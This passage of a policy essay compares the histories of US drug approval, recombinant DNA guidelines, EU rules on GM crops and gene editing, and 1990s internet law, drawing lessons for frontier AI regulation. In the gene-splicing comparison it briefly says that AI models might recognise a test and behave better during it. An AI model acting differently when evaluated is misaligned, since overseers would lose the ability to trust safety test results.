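The argument about backlash assumes that people survive the accident and then overreact to it, so it doesn't cover the catastrophe that safety-oriented writers fear most. It can still persuade people who don't share that fear. Seeing one company's mistake threaten all of their businesses was enough to persuade American utilities to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants.

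## Drug approval in the United States

The United States has regulated new medicines in a precautionary way since 1938. A company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about a new drug before selling it, and the FDA can refuse. Congress made the system much stricter in 1962, and Congress and the FDA relaxed parts of it from the late 1980s onwards. Enough time has passed since then for researchers to estimate how many people the faster approvals helped and how many they harmed, which nobody can yet do for the nuclear reforms of 2026.

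### The two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Demanding more evidence prevents some harmful approvals but delays more good drugs. Better evidence reduces both errors, but collecting it usually takes time.

Suppose a drug has a probability p of doing harm H, and otherwise does an amount of good B. A regulator who cares equally about both should approve it if

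p × H < (1 − p) × B

If H and B are the same size, this holds for any p below 50 per cent. But suppose the regulator gets ten times as much blame for a harm as credit for an equal benefit. The left-hand side is then ten times as large, and the regulator approves the drug only if p is below about 9 per cent. Drugs with a risk between 9 and 50 per cent would do more good than harm on average, but this regulator would not approve them.

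As Dickinson argued, the FDA tends to be blamed more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying useful ones, because deaths from delay are mostly invisible. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

Deaths from delay are also easy to miscount. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug then unavailable in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the middle of the decade. Wardell had picked the wrong drug, but he was probably right that delay was killing people, because related drugs without these side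 effects later proved to save lives after heart attacks.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

American drug law tightened after disasters, as the regulatory ratchet predicts. In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed over 100 people. No law required the company to test the mixture. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and gave the FDA at most 180 days to object.

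In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on a different complaint, that companies used exaggerated claims to sell minor variants of old drugs at high prices. His bill would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. It injured over 10,000 babies, many born with short or missing limbs. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of its safety. But the company seeking approval had given it to over a thousand American doctors for loosely supervised trials. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously in October 1962, less than a year after the drug was withdrawn in West Germany.

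The amendments made three main changes:

- Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.
- The FDA no longer had a deadline.
- The FDA could supervise clinical trials and stop them.

The FDA's power over clinical trials was a direct response to thalidomide. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the drug, which worked well as a sedative and had been kept off the American market under the old safety rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted the effectiveness requirement for years, and after the scandal he had the votes to pass it.

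President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, which she deserved. It's hard to think of an official who became a national hero by approving a good drug early. The FDA eventually approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a bone marrow cancer in 2006, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

### Peltzman's before-and-after study

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He reported that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

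Drug introductions had begun to decline before the amendments, falling from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before they passed. To account for this, Peltzman built a model that predicted introductions from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model explained most of the earlier variation and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

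Losing those drugs would have done little harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have stopped prescribing the useless drugs after a few years of experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 per cent of their markets after a year and still had 8.3 per cent three years later. He also checked the list of drugs that California would pay for under its public assistance programme. The list, which expert advisers helped to compile, included 43 per cent of the drugs from before the amendments and 29 per cent of the later ones.

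Peltzman concluded that the amendments saved patients very little money on useless drugs and cost them $330 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude, but his general conclusion became widely known after Milton Friedman presented it in *Newsweek*, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976).

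Peltzman's model rests on 15 years of data and can't rule out that useful drugs were becoming harder to find. Between 1960–61 and 1966–71, American introductions fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones, whereas the model puts them 66 per cent below the expected level, so part of the decline may have been common to both countries. Peltzman answered that American rules also discouraged British companies, which wanted to sell in both markets. Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variant, and FDA officials said that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

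The assumption about doctors is weaker still. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and think it works. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including some that had sold well for decades, so steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. The review doesn't refute Peltzman, because many of these products were combinations of older ingredients, which he left out of his main estimate.

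*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which claims that the FDA does more harm than good overall, makes another argument against the efficacy rule. Once a drug is on the market, American doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, even if no one has proved to the FDA that it treats them. Critics see this "off-label" use as evidence that medicine can manage without the rule. But David Radley and colleagues found in 2006 that about 73 per cent of off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

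The amendments very probably delayed good drugs and stopped companies from developing others. Peltzman's estimate of the net loss is much less certain, especially because it leaves out any improvement in drug safety.

### What AIDS activists changed

Economists had been complaining about slow approvals for 15 years when AIDS patients took up the cause. In October 1988 over a thousand protesters from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. One wore a jacket asking friends to drop his body on the agency's steps if he died of AIDS.

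The protesters succeeded because the regulator could see who they were, which it normally can't do with people harmed by slow drug approval. They knew what they were dying of and which drugs they wanted, and many were young and well organised. Their success also fits Olson's theory, since they were a small group with a lot at stake.

The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months in 1987. In 1992 it adopted a general rule called accelerated approval. For a serious disease, a company could rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, an HIV drug could win approval by raising the number of immune cells in the blood, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. The company then had to run further trials to find out.

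The rule worked well for HIV treatment. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination therapy effective, in 42 days. American AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997.

But some activists had themselves begun to worry about how fast drugs were being approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a similar drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial. Its members had found that early access was less useful when nobody knew which drugs worked.

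### Paying for faster review

Also in 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies agreed to pay a fee with each application, which had risen to about $4.7 million by 2026. The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide on most standard applications within 12 months and on most urgent ones within six. It could still reject applications, and the standard of evidence stayed the same.

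The Government Accountability Office reported that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Nicholas Downing and colleagues later found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review new drugs, compared with 366 days at the European Medicines Agency.

Much of the delay came from having too few people to read the applications, so Congress could reduce it by paying for more reviewers rather than by repealing a rule. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which forces legislators to look at it again. Critics worry that an agency that depends on industry fees will be too friendly to industry. Deadlines can cause trouble too. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times.

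Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that faster review saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They used drug sales to estimate how much patients gained from earlier access, then converted that gain into years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the fee law that sped up review and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

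The upper bound is probably too low, however, because of the painkiller Vioxx. Philipson and colleagues relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and these pointed to 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. Most side effects go unreported. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues instead compared the medical records of patients who took different painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and about 44 per cent of such cases are fatal. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death cost 16.2 years of life, so even the lower figure gives

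88,000 × 0.44 × 16.2 ≈ 627,000 life-years

This is more than twice the highest estimate of the gains from faster review. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that the estimate of these deaths came from a mathematical model full of assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx without the fee law. But the agency took only six months to approve it, in May 1999, and a large trial that found extra heart attacks reported its first results the following March. At the 1993 pace, the FDA would probably still have been reviewing the drug when those results came out.

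So it isn't clear that faster review saved lives overall during those years. Most of the quick decisions may have been good, but one mistake with a widely used drug could have cancelled out their benefits. Safety-oriented writers similarly worry that one very large AI failure could outweigh a good average record.

### Drugs that later trials didn't support

Accelerated approval carries its own risk, because a drug can improve a surrogate measure without helping patients. In 1989 a large trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats more than doubled patients' risk of dying.

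In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that women lived longer, and the agency revoked that approval in 2011. The FDA took much longer to remove Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. It approved the drug in 2011, and a follow-up trial published in 2019 found no benefit. The manufacturer fought to keep selling it, and the FDA didn't withdraw approval until April 2023.

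Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs after at least five years and found that only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in follow-up trials. The other drugs may also work, because some trials were unfinished and others measured tumour growth again rather than survival. But patients took these drugs, with their side effects and high prices, without knowing whether they helped.

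In late 2022 Congress tightened accelerated approval a little. The FDA can now require a follow-up trial to be under way before it grants this approval, and it has a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. Congress kept the fast route and fixed one of its weaknesses, which is closer to maintenance than to regulation that only gets stricter.

### Operation Warp Speed

The fastest major approvals in the FDA's history did not require a new drug law. In May 2020 the Trump administration started Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines. Drug companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, and build factories only once a product looks likely to succeed. The government instead paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped the stages of testing. Taxpayers would lose money if a vaccine failed, but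 companies still ran the main safety trials.

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress let the FDA authorise medical products in an emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. The FDA still told Covid-19 vaccine companies in October 2020 to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, despite objections from the White House. On 11 December it authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, whose trial had enrolled about 44,000 people. The authorisation came three weeks after the application and 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

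Estimates of the lives saved by COVID vaccines worldwide range from about 2.5 million over four years to more than 14 million in the first year. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* credits their accelerated approval with "unprecedented net benefits", partly because it also helped the wider economy. Mulligan adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones, so delay is less safe than it looks.

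The FDA also made a mistake with the same emergency power. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID patients on very little evidence. It revoked the authorisation in June, after a large trial found no benefit.

Operation Warp Speed shows that a slow agency can act quickly when it has money, legal powers prepared in advance and a single urgent goal. The program was also lucky that scientists had been working on similar vaccines for years. Deaths from delay were on the news every night, while deaths from delayed treatments for cancer or old age rarely get that coverage.

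### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, tried to speed up reviews of ordinary drugs. A pilot program announced that June offered vouchers for drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet need or moving production to the United States. The vouchers were meant to cut reviews from 10 to 12 months to one or two. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

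Critics objected mainly to who was making the decisions. A council that included political appointees helped oversee the reviews, and some companies with vouchers had met President Trump's demands for lower prices. The health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch calls the scheme "the worst of both worlds", because it risked political influence and many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). The FDA issued no new vouchers after Makary resigned in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the scheme, though the health department says it is still running.

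In February 2026, Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the agency's head of vaccines and biological drugs, announced a larger change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary 2026). The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the FDA had long taken to mean two good trials. One trial plus supporting evidence would now normally be enough.

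The second trial reduces the risk of approving a drug because of a chance result. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in any one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in two independent trials. Supporting evidence used in place of a second trial, which might come from animal studies or related drugs, has to provide some of that protection.

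But the change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and over a third of the new uses the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012 relied on a single main trial. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) therefore doubts Makary's prediction of a "surge" in drug development. The policy also may not last. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, retreated from policies that Makary had announced in journals.

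Some other reforms deal with diseases too rare for ordinary trials. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation in about six months. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a drug made for one patient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February 2026 that would let developers of such therapies rely partly on a plausible account of how the treatment corrects the cause of the disease.

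The FDA has been losing the staff who made the 1992 reform work. It had over 1,000 unfilled jobs in November, after many employees left in 2025 (Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Even if an agency promises to review an application in one month, it still needs experienced people to read it. Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

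### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for binding safety rules on frontier models but faster approval of the medicines that AI may help discover. Amodei thinks AI itself will create unfamiliar dangers very quickly. In medicine, he worries more that regulators set up for a slower pace won't be able to handle the number of new drugs.

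A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Amodei attributes part of that time to the assumption that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produces better candidates, that assumption will become too pessimistic. Trials could also be smaller, because demonstrating an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many participants.

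He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of slower tests. AI might help choose the right dose of a drug or predict whether it is toxic, which would make some animal studies unnecessary. It might also simulate the untreated group in a trial, so that the trial needs fewer patients. If the standards already exist, companies can use these methods as soon as they work.

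This targets the right part of the process, because trials take up most of the time. The FDA's own review takes 10 to 12 months, so even a voucher that saves eight months shortens the whole process by less than a tenth.

Amodei's hope for new surrogate endpoints in aging and brain disease is riskier. Such endpoints are attractive because a trial of a drug against aging could otherwise take decades, and Bostrom's calculation shows how much might depend on the result. But in 2021 the FDA relied on a surrogate endpoint, the removal of a protein called amyloid from the brain, to give accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The agency's outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence of benefit inadequate, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024 without completing the follow-up trial. AI could help find better surrogates, but researchers would still have to check that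 they predict what happens to patients.

Amodei acknowledges the danger of "snake-oil drugs", and his company stands to gain if drugs developed with AI reach the market sooner. His distinction between AI and medicine is still reasonable, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug before most of the population has taken it, while a dangerous AI model might do widespread harm before anyone could stop it. But officials with the power to block AI models would, like drug reviewers, be blamed more for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. Delaying a safe model for a year might harm patients who needed a drug it would have helped discover, and nobody would know who those patients were.

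## Gene splicing: rules that loosened in the laboratory and hardened on European farms

Patients played a large part in loosening American drug rules, but the country's rules for gene splicing loosened within a few years of taking effect mainly because biologists came to think they had overestimated the danger. European governments tightened their rules when gene splicing reached farms and kept them tight for a quarter of a century, although the technology had caused no disaster in the United States or Europe. The difference therefore probably has more to do with who made the rules and what people objected to than with the technology.

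### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the second step, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Two years later researchers reported that an enzyme could cut DNA from different organisms so that the pieces stuck together, which made it easy to produce such combinations, known as recombinant DNA.

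In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg's group admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the halt.

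The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt but now wanted to end it without such categorical restrictions.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of an experiment. The lowest level required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and a few, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, were to be postponed.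 The statement called for stricter protection at the start, with revisions "upward or downward" as people learned more.

A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, adopted these as interim rules the day after the conference. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976, three years after scientists first raised the alarm as a group. The guidelines directly bound only researchers with NIH money. But *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies soon imposed them too, and that most companies complied voluntarily.

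### How the guidelines loosened

Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says this was partly because molecular biologists had done most of the writing without enough advice from experts on infection. Those experts knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. When volunteers swallowed it, it survived in their guts for only a few days. Experts reviewed this kind of evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and largely dismissed the fear of an epidemic.

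Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the danger directly. They put DNA from a virus that readily infects mice into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In the main experiments, the mice didn't catch the virus. An opponent of the research had sued to block this test of its risks. In March 1978 a court refused to block it, and the results appeared the following year.

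Even so, the first revision took 30 months. The 1976 guidelines said that the NIH would revise them often but didn't say how. Officials also had to write an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act, and they didn't finish it until October 1977. Further hearings and reviews took up most of 1978.

The revised guidelines, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments and set up a procedure for later changes. The NIH would publish a proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and its director would then decide. The NIH lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used.

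The committee also stopped short of abolishing the rules. In 1981 the biologist Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments.

Three conditions made this possible. There were few laboratories, and most depended on federal grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules without a law. The main fear was specific enough to test on mice. And the rules were only guidelines, which Fredrickson preferred partly because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. They remained guidelines partly by luck. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, some of which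 included licences or a total moratorium. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. If one had, Congress might have had to vote again each time the rules were relaxed.

The precautions seem to have hindered research only modestly. In 1978 a Harvard team had to borrow a high-security laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene. The company Genentech used artificial DNA, which faced looser restrictions, and insulin from its bacteria won American approval in 1982. Still, Berg told a television interviewer in 1977 that he didn't know whether he would call for the halt again (Distillations).

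In the three decades after the guidelines, recombinant DNA research didn't accidentally create any new epidemic germs. The NIH had dropped most of the precautions by 1982, so it's more likely that the original fears were exaggerated than that the precautions worked.

### Judging their own work

Berg chose the people who attended Asilomar, and nearly all of them were experts in the field they were judging. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, wrote in an open letter that their profession couldn't regulate the research wisely on its own, and asked for public participation. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH would be regulating research it also paid for. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same conflict of interest with nuclear power.

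The scientists were probably too strict in judging their own work, rather than too lenient, because they knew too little about infection. The criticism about what they left out is harder to answer. The organisers wanted to discuss laboratory hazards, and they set aside biological weapons, changes to human genes and the question of who would own the results. This made agreement possible in three and a half days, but somebody still had to deal with the other questions, and the guidelines offered little help with them.

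In 1978 the government added more members from outside biology to the NIH committee. Fredrickson feared they wouldn't understand the science but later decided they had helped calm the dispute.

### The European halt

The European Union had required approval for genetically modified (GM) crops since 1990 and had approved several, including a maize that makes its own insecticide. From October 1998 it approved no new ones for more than five years. No law imposed this halt. Approvals needed votes from national governments, and in June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block new crops until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

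GM food hadn't made anyone ill. But in 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. So an accident led to the tightening, as the regulatory ratchet predicts, although the accident involved beef, not GM food.

A 2001 directive then required an environmental risk assessment for each crop, monitoring after approval, and renewal within ten years. Approvals resumed in 2004, mostly for imports, but growing the crops in Europe remained very difficult. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize to farmers. In 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission, which runs the approval process, had unlawfully failed to act on the application, but the maize still didn't get approval for cultivation. A 2015 law let countries ban approved crops for reasons other than safety,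 and more than half did. Farmers in the EU now grow one GM crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Similar evidence had led to looser rules in American laboratories, but it changed very little in Europe, because many opponents also disliked industrial farming and corporate control of seeds, and feeding trials could not resolve those objections.

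### Gene editing and the 2026 law

Since the 1930s plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and kept the useful plants. The 2001 directive exempts these methods because of their long safety record. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, let a breeder change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive covers plants made with the new methods. Breeders therefore needed a full GM assessment to sell a plant with one deliberate change, but not to sell one with thousands of random mutations.

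The ruling followed the text of the directive reasonably well, but the directive was older than the technology. According to the European Commission, national governments asked for a study in 2019. The Commission published it in 2021 and in 2023 proposed a law to change the rules. Parliament and the Council adopted the law on 17 June 2026, and it will apply from July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

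The new law divides edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most GM rules, though their seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers can't use them. More heavily altered plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation. So does any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the change. These exclusions reflect what kind of farming Europeans want more than how risky the edit is.

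The law leaves the rules for older GM crops largely intact. It also offers no easier route for edited animals or microbes, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. European lawmakers only had to accept that some new plants didn't belong under the old rules, without admitting that those rules were too strict. That is probably an easier way to loosen a controversial rule, but it doesn't help anyone still subject to the original one.

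The change may not last. Slovakia and a group led by German organic breeders have asked the EU's courts to review it, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

### What the European rules cost and protected

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that EU farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more a year if they could grow GM crops wherever it made sense. The gain is under 1 per cent of what European farming adds to the economy, but the estimate leaves out crops that nobody developed because the European market was closed. Emma Kovak and colleagues calculated in 2022 that growing GM crops in Europe as widely as elsewhere could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions. Most of the reduction would come from higher yields, which would spare land in other countries.

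The greatest harm to people may have occurred outside Europe. Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting GM maize in 2006. European attitudes and fear of losing European customers influenced African governments, but those governments also had their own reasons for delaying, so the EU doesn't deserve all the blame.

Defenders say the rules protected choice. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, argues in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that consumers and the market kept GM crops out of European fields, and that strict rules let other kinds of farming survive alongside them. If consumers would have refused the crops, Park's figure is too high, but the growing restrictions were also less necessary, since labels would have been enough. Small breeders also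 worry that patents on edited plants will make them dependent on large companies. This concern led lawmakers to require a study of the patents' effects.

The rules also did much more to keep GM crops off European farms than to keep them out of the European food supply. Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed its animals, and the meat and milk from those animals need no GM label.

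### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| Condition | American laboratories | European farms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body has leverage over most developers | Yes, through grants | No, governments were divided | No |
| Officials can revise the rules without a new law | Yes | Mostly no | Depends on the rule |
| Tests can settle the main fear | Largely | For health, but not for farming or ownership | Only in part |
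| Objections are mainly about safety | Mostly | No | No |

Frontier AI has few developers, just as few laboratories did gene splicing at first. But private investors pay for most of the AI work, and the developers compete across national borders. Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, whereas the AI company employees who called for slower development in 2026 had to ask their government for help.

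Rules for AI come in both forms. A company can rewrite its safety policy in a week, which makes the policy easy to correct but also to weaken. The EU's AI rules are legislation, so major changes have to go through the same institutions that spent three years on gene editing.

The biggest difference between gene splicing and AI is in the safety evidence. K-12 was essentially the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so earlier reassuring results still applied. Developers replace a frontier model within months, and the next one may have abilities that nobody tested. AI models might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which bacteria can't do. Good results can still justify looser rules for a particular model or a narrow use, but they are weaker evidence about its successors.

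Some of the conditions that kept European rules strict also apply to AI. People worry about its effects on jobs and art and about the power of large companies, as well as about safety, and better safety tests won't resolve those other objections. Anger at social media could also make people distrust AI, as mad cow disease made Europeans distrust GM crops. But early GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw little reason to want them. Many people already use AI every day and would notice if it disappeared, so a halt like the European one would be harder to sustain.

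Governments can't choose most of these conditions, but they can include a revision procedure in an AI rule from the start, which the NIH did only on its second attempt. They can also decide in advance what test results would justify relaxing the rule. The procedure would have to make tightening as quick as loosening, since a rule that suits this year's models may be too weak for next year's.

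## The commercial internet

Companies need approval to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, but they have never needed it to open a website. In the 1990s the American government decided to keep it that way, and the commercial internet became the main precedent for permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms afterwards.

### Three decisions in the 1990s

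The first decision, now called Section 230, was part of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect children by restricting indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down two of the act's provisions the next year, but Section 230 survived.

The sponsors of Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, were responding to two court rulings. One court had decided that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for allegedly defamatory messages on its boards. Another ruled against a rival, Prodigy, which did remove messages that broke its guidelines and therefore looked more like a publisher. So a company could make itself liable by trying to moderate its boards. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. Under Section 230, an online service is not the publisher of what other people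 post, and it can take down objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable.

Judges soon read Section 230 very broadly. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company, which he said was slow to act. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that he couldn't sue the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) reports that Congress had amended the section only twice, in 1998 to make services tell customers about parental controls and in 2018 to allow certain lawsuits over sex trafficking.

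The second decision was the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997. It called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid new rules and taxes, partly because attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". The framework thus treated the pacing problem as a reason to hold back from regulating. On privacy, the administration preferred self-regulation but promised to reconsider if it failed.

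The Framework was less hands-off than its reputation. It called for strong copyright protection and fair access to telephone networks. It also promoted encryption that would let the authorities recover the keys, and the government still restricted exports of stronger products. The government dropped most of these security restrictions a few years later, in 2000.

The third decision was the 1998 *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, which stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out electronic commerce. The ban was supposed to last three years, but Congress extended it eight times and made it permanent in 2016, when the internet was already an established industry. States that had taxed access before 1998 could continue only until June 2020.

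The temporary exemption became permanent, as critics of regulation often say temporary rules do. The Framework described how this can happen when it urged countries to agree on tariff-free internet trade "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", since exemptions create vested interests too.

Another tax advantage did end. Under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling about a mail-order company, online shops often didn't have to collect sales tax in states where they had no premises. Congress could have changed the rule but left it in place for 26 years, until the court reversed its ruling in 2018.

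### Did light rules make Silicon Valley?

The law professor Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, makes the best-developed case that they did. People usually credit Silicon Valley's success to its universities and venture capital. Chander thinks these explain why it did better than other parts of the United States, but not why its companies also beat those of Europe and Asia. He attributes that to differences in law between the countries.

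The law had its effect through investors. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in about 2005, considering a start-up that lets millions of people share text, photos and videos. If the start-up is liable for what its users post, one lawsuit could wipe out the investment. Otherwise, the main risk is ordinary business failure. Section 230 removed much of the legal risk, and a 1998 copyright law gave similar protection to hosts that take down infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

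Chander's most striking example of the opposite is Japan. Google and Yahoo feared that copying web pages to index them might violate Japanese copyright law, so they kept their search servers outside the country. Japan legalised such copying in 2009, but by then the two American companies already dominated its search market.

Chander received research funding from Google. He also admits that light rules harmed people with little privacy or legal protection.

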